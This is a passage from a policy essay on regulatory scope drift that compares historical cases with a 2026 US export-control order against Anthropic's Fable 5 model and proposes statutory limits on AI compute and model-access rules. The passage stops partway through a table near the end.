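- give officials early access to its most capable models, and to their safeguards, before a broad release;
- tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security;
- work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that Commerce dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. But Anthropic described the commitments as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals, so outsiders can't tell which ones Commerce had demanded. Italy's Garante, by contrast, published its nine conditions for ChatGPT's return.

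### Emergency measure or product regulation

On one reading, Commerce used an emergency power much as Congress intended. ECRA allows interim controls, and is-informed letters exist so that BIS can act before a dangerous item leaves the country. The models had real offensive abilities, the government had just learned of a weakness, and the restriction ended after 18 days. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS may have wanted only to control what these particular models could produce, without claiming authority over AI models generally.

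The other reading is that Commerce turned export control into a way of regulating the safety of a consumer product, which would be conversion in Mahoney and Thelen's sense. The complaint was about the quality of Fable 5's safeguards, which matter just as much when an American criminal uses the model. The fix was a better filter for all users. None of the commitments Anthropic published would limit what it sells to foreigners, and the first is about testing future models before anyone, including Americans, gets them. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set by statute.

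The first reading may well explain why Commerce acted on the night of June 12, but it explains much less of what followed. If Commerce had only wanted to keep a risky model from foreign spies, it would have needed the company to repair the model, and perhaps limit who could use it, but not to cooperate on later releases. The terms resemble the department's 1996 encryption scheme, which let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a recovery feature for the police. Unlike these terms, the 1996 scheme was a published regulation that applied to every exporter.

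Hostility to Anthropic may also be part of the explanation for the order. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk in February, and officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. But hostility is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because within two weeks the government asked Anthropic's main competitor to hold back a model as well.

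### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary scheme

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. It had planned an open release, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of trusted partners and shared their names with officials. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, so the restriction lasted about 12 days.

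No agency had applied export law to GPT-5.6. That law could have kept the model from foreigners, but it doesn't restrict sales to Americans, who also had to wait. OpenAI agreed to limit domestic sales, though no published rule required it to.

The June 2 framework did not exist yet, and its designers had until August 1 to finish it. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

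When OpenAI agreed, its officials had just watched a competitor lose its best product overnight. A company that complied could expect a delay of a few weeks, while one that refused risked a shutdown of unknown length after customers had come to rely on its model. But the government is also a large customer, and OpenAI might have agreed without any threat, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the threat was the reason.

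Kessler's testimony is better evidence. Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. This added a penalty for staying out of a voluntary scheme. The order's disclaimer still held, since nobody had created a licensing requirement under that section, but BIS would use another law against a company that stayed out.

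Writers with very different politics called this licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reported that its author had predicted such a regime when Trump signed the order and now considered the prediction correct. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called it a "licensing system in disguise". Their agreement is some evidence for this view, though they were all reasoning from the same two cases. Under a strict definition, licensing makes it illegal to release a model without permission, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic faced such a rule before launch. But the government showed in June that it could remove a model after release, which developers will fear nearly as much.

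### The framework in December 2026

The agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, but the White House refused to disclose its contents or say who had seen it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The framework was still secret on September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages of records that revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In early November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

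In an October 13 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Adam Conner called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. He could not establish which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Conner also wrote the August Center for American Progress article that used the same label, so the two articles count as one opinion.

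His last question applied to an actual case. The administration had asked American developers not to give unreleased models to Britain's AI Security Institute, and reversed that request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report carried in Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The request did not help find weaknesses, since it applied to an institute that had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

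In October Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official who helps lead Trump's task force on AI, repeated the threat more openly. He vowed to use export controls and other powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's article *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. The South Korean broadcaster SBS reported that he gave the June order as an example. He spoke of technology that could benefit adversaries, which is a proper concern of export control. But a company's failure to cooperate is a different reason, and ECRA does not list it among its purposes.

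The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objected that the executive has no published criteria to meet and that companies have no appeal. It also warned that a president could use the same power against a model he considered too "woke". Nobody has shown that this has happened, but the secrecy would make it hard to detect. The framework's defenders can point out that the major developers also signed a nonbinding joint agreement after a White House meeting in late September, and that a government has good reason to keep its tests for dangerous abilities secret. The need for secrecy justifies classified benchmarks, but it is a poor reason to hide which models the framework covers or how a developer can challenge a decision.

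CAISI, the office with the technical staff, has become less independent. Officials asked it to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in the Associated Press' *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The center had lost staff, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its safety reports on some AI systems. Supporters of the new reporting arrangement hoped it would bring the center more influence and money.

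BIS has no public rule for AI models. Its November 2026 rule on remote access concerns chips in foreign data centers and closed what NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) described as a loophole. The same rule removed BIS's unenforced entry for model weights. As of December 2026, the control list therefore has no entry for AI models, although BIS could still restrict a model by private letter.

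## What the cases share, and whether a mismatched mandate causes drift

The five questions have these answers in the seven cases.

| Case | Purpose as written | Enforcer and its main job | What the rule gained | Who decided | What stopped or reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports, 1976–2000 | Arms control; in practice, protecting foreign eavesdropping | State (diplomacy), then Commerce (trade), both advised by the NSA | Software with no encryption in it; access for police | State and the NSA, later the White House | Industry pressure, a court defeat and free software |
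| Satellites, 1999–2014 | Keep missile know-how from China | State (diplomacy) | Arms licensing for ordinary satellites and parts, even for allies | Congress | Congress, in the defense act for fiscal 2013 |
| Bank secrecy since 1970 | Records useful to criminal, tax and regulatory investigators | Treasury (public finance), bank supervisors (sound banks), banks (profit) | Counterterrorism and crime prevention; pressure on lawful lenders | Congress; for the lenders, Justice and FDIC staff | Nothing for the reports; for the lenders, inquiries, a lawsuit and new leaders |
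| Council surveillance in the UK | Prevent or detect crime, or prevent disorder | Councils (local services) | School admissions and petty offenses | Council officials | A tribunal, bad publicity, budget cuts and the 2012 Act |
| Chatbots in Italy since 2023 | Protect personal data | The Garante (privacy) | Age checks and the treatment of minors | The Garante's president and board | Nothing so far, though a court annulled one fine |
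| AI chips since 2022 | Keep chips from China's army, weapons programs and human rights abuses | BIS (export licensing) | Limits on most countries, trade bargaining, a share of sales, rented computing | BIS, the White House and the Treasury | BIS dropped the worldwide limits; most of the rest remains |
| Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Keep items from foreign military intelligence | Commerce (trade) | All foreign users; promises about later models | Commerce Secretary Lutnick | Commerce, after 18 days |

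Lawmakers voted for the satellite transfer and most of the bank rules, so the resulting growth was not scope drift. Both cases still belong in the comparison because some of the same pressures affected them.

### Loose wording and fast, private tools

When a new problem comes up, officials usually check whether an existing rule covers it. If the rule's terms are loosely defined, they can nearly always conclude that it does. Bank examiners could call almost any unpopular customer a reputation risk, Poole's officials could call a disputed home address a matter of crime, and Commerce could call a chatbot "technology". The Garante could apply its rules without stretching any definition, because most chatbot conversations contain personal data.

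Exact wording did not stop the scope of the rules from growing either. BIS defines restricted chips by numerical thresholds, and it has changed the definition repeatedly since 2022. But it has to publish an amendment to change a threshold, so exact wording pushes officials toward layering, which is easier to see than conversion.

Officials also choose powers that work quickly and quietly. Commerce could bind Anthropic with one letter, while the Treasury had nothing as fast. A council officer needed only a colleague's signature to have someone followed, and bank examiners could act just by talking to a bank. These quick routes bypassed the people most likely to ask whether the rule fitted the problem.

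BIS is taking public comments on the November 2026 chip rule, but the rule also lets it impose the data-center license requirement privately, by telling one company that its items pose an unacceptable risk, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

### Experts elsewhere, and success judged on other work

An enforcer that can't tell which uses of an item are dangerous has to restrict the whole item or rely on the judgment of outside experts, who have their own interests. In June 2026 BIS had the power to restrict Fable 5, but the people who could test it were at CAISI, and Lutnick restricted the whole model for every foreigner. The State Department relied on the NSA for encryption, and the NSA wanted to keep reading foreign messages.

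Judging an agency on its main job can instead lead it to overuse its powers. Sir Christopher Rose, who oversaw council surveillance, attributed the councils' misuse to their duty to deal with minor offenses. Nobody judged the councils on how rarely they followed people, or the Garante on what users lost when ChatGPT went offline.

### Permissions that officials can trade

An official gives up almost nothing by granting a license that can be worth billions of dollars to the company that needs it. Officials can therefore ask for something in return, even something unrelated to the license's purpose. Commerce asked encryption exporters to develop recovery products for the police. Trump asked Nvidia and AMD for a share of their sales in China. Councils had nothing comparable to trade, because people can't bargain over surveillance they don't know about. Their drift consisted only of new targets.

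Leading AI companies may not mind more government control. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), an essay written before the order against Anthropic, argued that controlling access to a technology lets officials reward allies and punish enemies, and that leading AI companies can also benefit. The June 2 executive order gives no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get a new model early, which favors companies that already have contacts in the White House. One OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems. This is some evidence that large developers wanted more government control, but OpenAI liked it less a few weeks later, when it had to hold back GPT-5.6.

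### Nervous companies and borrowed powers

Companies often go further than a rule requires, for the same reasons that banks close the accounts of lawful customers. Websites removed the part of Kerberos that officials had exempted, and foreign satellite makers stopped using American parts altogether. A rule's practical reach can grow this way without officials changing its text.

The November 2026 rule extends this incentive to more companies. The law firm Katten warned in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the rule could affect anyone who owns, operates, finances or supplies a data center outside the United States, even in an allied country. A European bank might therefore ask who owns a data center's customers before lending to it, although BIS does not supervise European banks.

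Finally, an office that lacks a power can ask the office that has it for help. This is often ordinary and lawful, and Marisman (2012) described the legal rules for an "interagency marketplace" in which agencies trade services. Drift is a risk because the borrowing office has its own purpose. In 1996 the Justice Department got a vote on disputed encryption licenses while the White House was making police access part of export policy. Later, Justice Department lawyers used banks to fight consumer fraud.

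Only two of these causes come from a mismatched mandate: the relevant expertise is held outside the agency, and the agency's success is judged on other work. An agency created for AI could still have loosely worded powers, send private letters and bargain with licenses. It would also deal with nervous companies and with other departments that wanted to borrow its authority.

### How effort moves to the task that counts

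Economists have a standard explanation of why agencies favor the work that others judge them on. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure. For example, if a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend their time on the basic skills that the tests measure and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

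In a simple version of the model, a worker spends t₁ hours on a task that the employer can measure and t₂ hours on one that it can't. The employer pays a fixed salary plus a bonus of α for each hour's worth of measured output. Effort costs the worker C(t₁ + t₂), which depends on the total hours but not on how the worker divides them. The worker therefore chooses the hours that maximize

α × t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

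A worker who moves an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one does no extra work and earns α more, so any bonus leads the worker to move every hour. Without a bonus, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and will follow instructions. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assumed that people willingly work up to some limit without a bonus, so a fixed salary still gets work done.

Suppose an export official is happy to work 40 hours a week, and working longer costs the official, in dollars, half the square of the extra hours. The official licenses ordinary exports and checks the safeguards of AI models. Managers can count the licenses but not the checks. Each task is worth 10 times the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hours are worth the most.

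On a fixed salary, the official follows instructions and divides the week equally, for a total value of 10√20 + 10√20 = 89.4. With a bonus of $5 an hour for licensing, the official works until one more hour would cost $5, which happens at 45 hours. All 45 go to licensing, so the total value is 10√45 = 67.1.

| Pay | Hours on licensing | Hours on AI models | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 20 | 20 | 89.4 |
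| Salary plus $5 bonus for licensing | 45 | 0 | 67.1 |

The official works five hours longer but produces a quarter less. Even a one-cent bonus would move all the hours to licensing. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract of this kind has no bonus, even when the worker doesn't mind risk.

The result changes if one task makes the other easier, because a bonus for the measured task can then improve both. Tracing where chips go serves both ordinary export enforcement and AI control, so BIS may do it well. Testing a chatbot's safeguards has little in common with BIS's other work.

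This model explains the neglect of a rule better than its expansion. An agency that cared only about its main job would enforce an AI rule badly but have no reason to expand it. The model can explain a change of purpose only if the two tasks are two uses of the same rule. For example, officials can use a chip license to keep chips from an army, but then nobody sees the harm they prevented. They can also use it to win a trade concession, which they can announce the same day. If officials get credit only for visible results, they will put their effort into bargaining.

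### Agencies with several goals

*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) applied this reasoning to government. Congress can't pay an agency a commission, but it can cut its budget, hold hostile hearings or take away part of its work. Biber predicted that agencies would put too much effort into goals that are easy to measure and too little into hard-to-measure goals that interfere with them. For example, critics accuse the US Forest Service of putting timber production ahead of conservation.

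Biber argued that the distortion would occur even if no industry had captured the agency and its staff wanted exactly what Congress wanted. An agency could try to invent better measures of its neglected goals, but Biber thought that habit and its staff's professional outlook would often prevent this.

Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, tested whether agencies with competing jobs perform worse. The White House budget office had scored federal programs from 0 to 100 on how well they met their goals, and he combined those scores into scores for 144 agencies. The 38 agencies that both regulated and did other work averaged 47.9, while the other 106 averaged 56.9. The gap was about 9.5 points after he allowed for each agency's funding and political leaning.

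If Biber is right, an agency with two jobs should do one well at the expense of the other. But in Carrigan's mixed agencies, regulatory programs averaged 49.0 and the others 48.2. These averages could hide agencies that favored opposite sides, but they seem to fit general confusion better than diverted effort. A staff survey weakly supports this reading. About 29% of employees in mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% in agencies that did not regulate.

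The scores have a political bias. The Bush administration ran the scoring program, and agencies with a more conservative reputation scored higher by a margin about as large as the effect of mixing jobs. The scores also measure whether programs met their goals, not whether rules expanded beyond those goals. A later study, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan 2018), found that agencies with more programs performed worse, which fits the earlier result.

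Separating the jobs is not always better. The Minerals Management Service regulated offshore drilling, promoted offshore development and collected revenue from it. After the 2010 Gulf oil spill, the Interior Department blamed these conflicting missions and divided them among three agencies. Carrigan thought political and public support for drilling had also shaped the service's priorities, so a separate regulator might have faced the same pressure. The formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) implies that one organization can do better than two when the tasks need close coordination. Testing AI models and restricting them may need such coordination, and Commerce had given these tasks to separate offices.

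### Agencies that check one another

J. R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman proposed that Congress could protect a neglected goal by letting another agency argue for it. Biber called this the "agency as lobbyist" model, and contrasted it with giving the second agency power to block a decision, as the US Fish and Wildlife Service can do for endangered species. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) looked more broadly at areas where Congress gives several agencies overlapping or divided powers. It argued that agencies that have to work together also monitor each other, which helps Congress control them.

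The main example was a joint rule on cars by the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The agencies shared data and examined each other's cost estimates. The highway agency revised parts of its model after seeing the environmental agency's research, but each kept its own model.

Export control is less encouraging. Other departments had no formal chance to object to the June 2026 order, and when the Justice Department got a vote on encryption licenses, it represented police interests. One agency's lobbying can therefore correct another's neglect and also add a new purpose.

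Freeman and Rossi acknowledged some of these dangers. One agency may dominate the others, or two may collude, for example by sharing money to get around a spending ban that applies to only one of them. They also used "drift" for any departure from what lawmakers wanted, including doing too little. Much of their case for coordination concerns agencies that neglect their duties, so it is weaker evidence about rules that expand.

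### Direction from the White House or ministers

If a president decides what a rule is for, the enforcer's mandate may matter little. The November 2026 rule fits this explanation, since BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, reportedly after months of resistance from Commerce. The revenue-sharing deal with Nvidia and AMD also fits, since Trump negotiated the percentage himself.

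The June order is harder to classify because the Commerce Secretary signed it but the White House may have prompted it. If Commerce acted on its own, its trade mandate did not restrain it. A department that promotes exports should have hesitated to cut off all of an American company's foreign customers, as it did to restrict Nvidia's chips. The difference may be that restricting Nvidia threatened trade talks with China, while Commerce risked little blame for shutting down Fable 5.

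Just Security saw the same methods in agencies with very different jobs when it compared the June 2 order with export controls on chips and with the Compact for Higher Education, which offered universities favorable access to federal money if they accepted new obligations. The officials who deal with universities have little in common with those who deal with chips except that they work for the same president, which supports the view that the direction came from above.

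It does not explain cases where nobody above the enforcer gave an order. Poole's officials chose on their own to follow a family, and British ministers had urged public bodies to use their surveillance powers less. The Garante acts independently of Italian ministers. FDIC staff were discouraging payday lending years before Operation Choke Point, partly because they thought the agency's own leaders disliked it.

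Evidence from dam licensing also suggests that presidents have limited influence. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission licenses hydropower dams and receives recommendations from fish and wildlife agencies. *Testing theories of agency behavior* (2001) analyzed 933 of these recommendations on 72 projects from 1980 to 1996. A new statute substantially changed the commission's decisions, while the arrival of the Clinton administration had a mixed effect. But presidents could not then dismiss the commissioners over policy, so the study probably understates a president's power over a Commerce Secretary.

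### Legislatures that approve the growth

Congress voted for the satellite transfer and for most of the growth in bank reporting, so agency mandates can't be the main explanation for the drift in those two cases. The State Department's mandate led to stricter controls on satellites, but Congress intended that result.

A statute can also direct an agency toward goals outside its usual work. *Balancing Environmental Protection and Energy Production in the Federal Hydropower Licensing Process* examined nearly 500 dam licenses from 1983 to 2005 and found that legislative and institutional constraints had by far the largest influence on the licensing commission. An energy agency could therefore give weight to rivers when the law required it, but ECRA gives BIS much less direction.

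For AI, Congress's position is less clear, since only the House has voted to control remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster noted that the November rule came amid predictions of intense congressional oversight, so officials may have acted partly to satisfy Congress before it acted. That would make the rule more democratic than it looks, though the House vote alone did not create a law. If Congress then left the rule in place, that would be weak evidence that it approved, because reversing a rule by statute takes a majority in both chambers and usually the president's signature.

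### Threats that did change

Some rules expanded because the danger increased. Chinese companies could rent chips that they were not allowed to buy, and Mythos was better at finding software flaws than earlier models. A government that ignored these changes would have failed to serve the rules' original purpose.

If an addition was made because of a new threat, it should cover roughly the people and items that pose that threat. The limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies does this fairly well. The June order did not, because it covered Canadian office workers and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Poole's officials were dealing with an oversubscribed school, not a new threat.

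The timing of a change can also show the reason for it. The administration promised licenses for Nvidia's H20 three months after restricting it. The chip can't have become much less useful to the Chinese army in that time, but the trade talks had progressed. The satellite controls had the opposite problem, staying the same while the danger shrank.

The November 2026 rule gives mixed evidence. According to Holland & Knight, it replaced a worldwide license requirement with narrower controls, which officials who only wanted more power probably wouldn't do. But it also restricted factories that make advanced chips for outside designers. Designers based in Israel can't qualify for "authorized" status and face immediate disruption unless they already had BIS's approval, even though the rule is mainly about China. BIS may have relied on an existing list of countries because it was easier than judging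 each company.

### Mismatched agencies that kept their scope

People wrote about these seven cases mostly because somebody had complained. Comparing only rules that grew can't show that mismatched mandates cause drift, because it leaves out the mismatched agencies whose rules stayed within bounds. Also, almost every agency that enforces an AI rule has a different main job, so nearly every case of drift would involve a mismatch even if the mismatch had no effect.

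The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is a counterexample. Its main job is collecting taxes, but since 1975 it has also paid the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The credit has grown a great deal because Congress raised it several times. The IRS has administered it imperfectly, and official estimates put improper payments at more than a fifth of the total in most recent years. But the IRS has not used the credit for purposes of its own.

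The law leaves the IRS little room for scope drift. Congress set who qualifies for the credit and how much they receive, and a worker whose claim the IRS rejects can go to the Tax Court. The IRS can't offer a larger credit in return for a favor. The mismatched mandate may have led to poor administration, as Biber would expect, but not to scope drift.

Other agencies with the same mandate as the ones that drifted also behaved differently. Several data-protection authorities, for example, investigated ChatGPT without blocking it.

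Some agencies with well-matched mandates drifted too. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, whose main job is fighting discrimination at work, stretched the law it enforces, and the Danish police, whose main job is catching criminals, extended their DNA database to every type of investigation. Both expanded rules that served their main job, so they had a stronger motive than an agency that saw the rule as a distraction.

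A mismatched mandate is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for drift. It seems to affect the direction of drift more than its likelihood. Poole's council used a crime-fighting power to manage school places, and trade officials treated security controls as something to exchange for trade concessions. The IRS example suggests that discretion matters more, because an agency with little choice over whom a rule covers has few ways to extend it.

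Even this conclusion rests on few cases. A better test would start with every rule that a legislature gave to an agency with another main job, including rules that nobody has complained about. Carrigan's study of 144 agencies comes closest, since he included agencies whether or not they had failed, but he did not measure how far their rules had moved from their original purposes.

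## Limits that can be written into compute and model-access rules

Congress kept the tax credit from drifting by leaving the IRS little discretion, and lawmakers can similarly limit the discretion of whichever agency enforces compute and model-access rules.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) drew up an early list of such limits in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that governments could oversee AI through its chips, which are easy to detect and count and come from very few suppliers. They also warned that the same controls could invade people's privacy and concentrate power. They therefore recommended that governments:

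- leave small-scale AI computing, and computing for anything other than AI, out of the controls;
- develop ways to check how people use computing power without exposing private data;
- impose controls in advance only where acting after the harm would not be enough;
- regularly review which technologies they control;
- attach limits of substance and procedure to every control.

These are principles rather than draft law. Newer proposals and bills add numbers and deadlines.

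### Stated and excluded purposes

A statute can state what a power is for and list purposes that officials may not use it for, such as raising revenue, winning trade concessions or influencing what chatbots tell people about politics. These limits make it harder to convert the power to a new use, because officials can no longer rely on loose wording to justify it.

ECRA's purposes are loose because "foreign policy" covers almost anything. Vidyanand Choudhary, a professor of information systems, made the same complaint about the Remote Access Security Act in Blaze Media's *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026). The bill would let Commerce regulate remote use of American technology by foreigners, including those in friendly countries, whenever the secretary found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

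The evidence on whether excluding certain purposes works is mixed. After the FDIC told its staff in 2015 not to rely on reputation risk alone, its regional directors reported no further recommendations to close accounts. But some British councils were still approving surveillance in 2009 on grounds they had lost the power to use in 2003. The disclaimer in the June 2 executive order applied only to the section containing it, so it did not stop Commerce from using export law ten days later.

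An exclusion therefore has to cover every power that officials might use instead. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, attempts this. It would create one procedure for restricting an AI model because of "imminent catastrophic risk" and bar all officials, including the president, from restricting a model on that ground in any other way. The bill's weak point is that officials could describe the danger as foreign espionage and argue that export law was still available.

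The cost of a closed list is that lawmakers can't foresee every legitimate use. Officials with mixed motives can also cite the permitted one.

### Thresholds and small-scale exemptions

A numerical threshold lets a university laboratory or small company see that a rule does not apply to it. It also avoids the ambiguity of loose wording and gives nervous companies less reason to do more than the rule requires. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) recommended a public screen for AI models based on computing power or abilities such as automated cyberattacks.

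The FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Officials could raise that number but not lower it, which would prevent an agency from gradually extending the rule to smaller developers. They would also have to review the number at least every two years and publish their reasons.

Older thresholds became too strict over time. The 40-bit limit on encryption did so as computers improved, and inflation made the $10,000 threshold for bank reports cover ordinary purchases. A threshold for AI training could instead become too loose. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 could be matched in 2029 with 5 × 10²⁵, and the rule would not cover the equally dangerous new model. Because officials could only raise the threshold, Congress would have to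 pass another law to cover it.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Democrat Ted Lieu, covers AI systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at market prices. If an Nvidia H100 rents for $2 an hour, that sum buys 50 million hours, or about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations at full speed. If the price halves, the same sum buys about 3.6 × 10²⁶, so the computing threshold rises without a new rule. The bill also exempts purely academic, personal and non-commercial use. But the Department of Homeland Security would update the definition of covered technology every year, and nothing in the bill prevents it from widening that definition.

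Companies can also design products just below a threshold, as Nvidia did after 2022.

### Separating testing from enforcement

The rules can assign model testing to one office and restrictions to another, with neither able to do the other's job. If the enforcer needs the testing office's finding before it acts, it can't rely on guesswork or a rival company's complaint. This helps when the enforcing agency lacks the relevant expertise.

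No such requirement applied to the June order. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, but its evaluations had little influence on the decision, which several presidential advisers and business leaders were fighting over. Rozenshtein noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had recently supported letting the government block models that outside assessors judged dangerous, provided the law guarded against political favoritism.

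The drawback is that a small office gains a veto, and other officials will want to influence that office. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. CAISI and BIS also both answer to the commerce secretary. Britain's AI Security Institute has nearly six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. It also lacks regulatory powers, but Transformer credited it with more influence across government. A tester can therefore have influence without a formal veto.

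### Written findings, notice and expiry

A written finding requires officials to state the danger and the evidence before they act, which counters the appeal of fast, private tools. The reasons may still be bad, as the form in Poole showed, but the finding leaves evidence that a tribunal can use. By contrast, nothing about the June episode appeared in the Federal Register, as The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* pointed out.

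A notice period gives the company time to fix the problem. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply in June, but it later trained a better filter. If the danger is real, though, notice leaves the product available in the meantime and can alert anyone who wants to exploit the weakness.

An expiry date makes officials justify an order again, but this helps only if the renewal involves someone new or new evidence. In Italy, the Garante's own board quickly ratified the order against ChatGPT that its president had signed.

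### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends the power to issue orders, not just a single order, unless lawmakers renew it. It addresses drift that builds up when nobody reconsiders an old rule, such as the satellite controls that Congress left unchanged for 14 years.

Sunset clauses have a poor record in export control. When the Export Administration Acts lapsed, presidents continued the controls under emergency law. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications through American companies, also lapsed on June 12, 2026, after Congress repeatedly failed to agree on renewal. But agencies expected to continue collecting under existing approvals until March 2027, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

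A sunset clause needs a provision that stops officials from continuing the same activity under another law. The clause could also let a useful control lapse because of an unrelated dispute in Congress.

### Bans on fees and side conditions

Officials have less reason to bargain over licenses if they can't ask for anything in return. ECRA's ban on license fees did not prevent the 15% payments from Nvidia and AMD or the later 25% tariff. A stronger ban would cover any payment connected to an approval, whatever officials called it.

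Payments are easier to define in a rule than promises. When Commerce withdrew the June controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable and future models", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Fixing Fable 5 addressed the weakness behind the order, but a promise about models that did not yet exist had much less to do with it.

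A law could allow only conditions that reduce the danger described in the written finding. The FRONTIER Act comes close, because each order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the secretary would have to end it once the company met them. The secretary would also have to end an order once the risk had passed, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

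Officials who control approval can add conditions over time, as happened in China. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes a registry that began as a light requirement applied after a model's release. Regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its agreement with "core socialist values". China's government doesn't face the courts and elections that American officials do, so this example shows only what an approval power makes possible.

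The drawback of banning side conditions is slower settlement. Anthropic may have got its models back sooner because it could offer cooperation while the technical dispute continued.

### Customer data and chip location

Checks on cloud customers produce records that police, tax officials and intelligence agencies would also like to use. To keep agencies from borrowing each other's powers, a law could let officials use the records to enforce the compute rule, require a court order for any other use, and set a date for deleting them.

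Such a limit can also block useful sharing. If bank reports had been restricted to their 1970 purposes, intelligence officers tracking terrorists could not have used them. Lawmakers could still openly decide to share records, as Congress did with these reports.

The two July bills do little to limit the reuse of companies' information. The Kill Switch Act exempts companies' nonpublic information from public-records requests but does not restrict other agencies' use of it. The FRONTIER Act would send incident reports to state attorneys general who asked for them, which may help enforcement but would also give prosecutors information collected under a safety rule.

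Choudhary also recommended safe harbors, which protect companies from penalties if they check their customers in good faith. In the earlier banking example, the bank lost $50 on the account even with closer checks, because it still expected $100 in fines. If those checks had protected it from fines, it would have made $50 and kept the customer. A cloud company would have the same reason to keep an Indonesian customer with complicated ownership. But a safe harbor can reward companies for completing a checklist that smugglers know how to pass.

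Location checks can reveal much less than customer records. A trusted server can send a chip a coded question and time the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond through optical fiber, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. This shows whether a chip sold to Singapore could be in Beijing, but not what the chip is computing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. A location rule should not also let officials switch chips off remotely, because that would give them something to bargain with.

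### The Atlantic Council proposal

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (July 2026) includes several of these limits.

Under the proposal, Commerce would first publish its criteria for restricting a model that is already on the market, and Congress would then put them into law. Congress would also define what the government may demand from developers. The criteria would cover the abilities that trigger a review, the notice period, and how a company could appeal an order or have it narrowed. They would also distinguish a bug the company can repair from a national security emergency, because no safeguard is perfect. Reddie (2026) argued in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a rule requiring models nobody can jailbreak might leave no useful model on the market.

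Congress would also give each agency a separate job. CAISI would review models, BIS could restrict a model only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI, and CISA would supply threat information. The proposal rejects a single lead agency for AI because the candidates do such different work. It prefers CAISI to the NSA as evaluator because CAISI works under public agreements with developers.

Finally, an emergency order would need a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm". The commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

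### The June 2026 order under that proposal

Suppose all of this had been law before Anthropic released Fable 5.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
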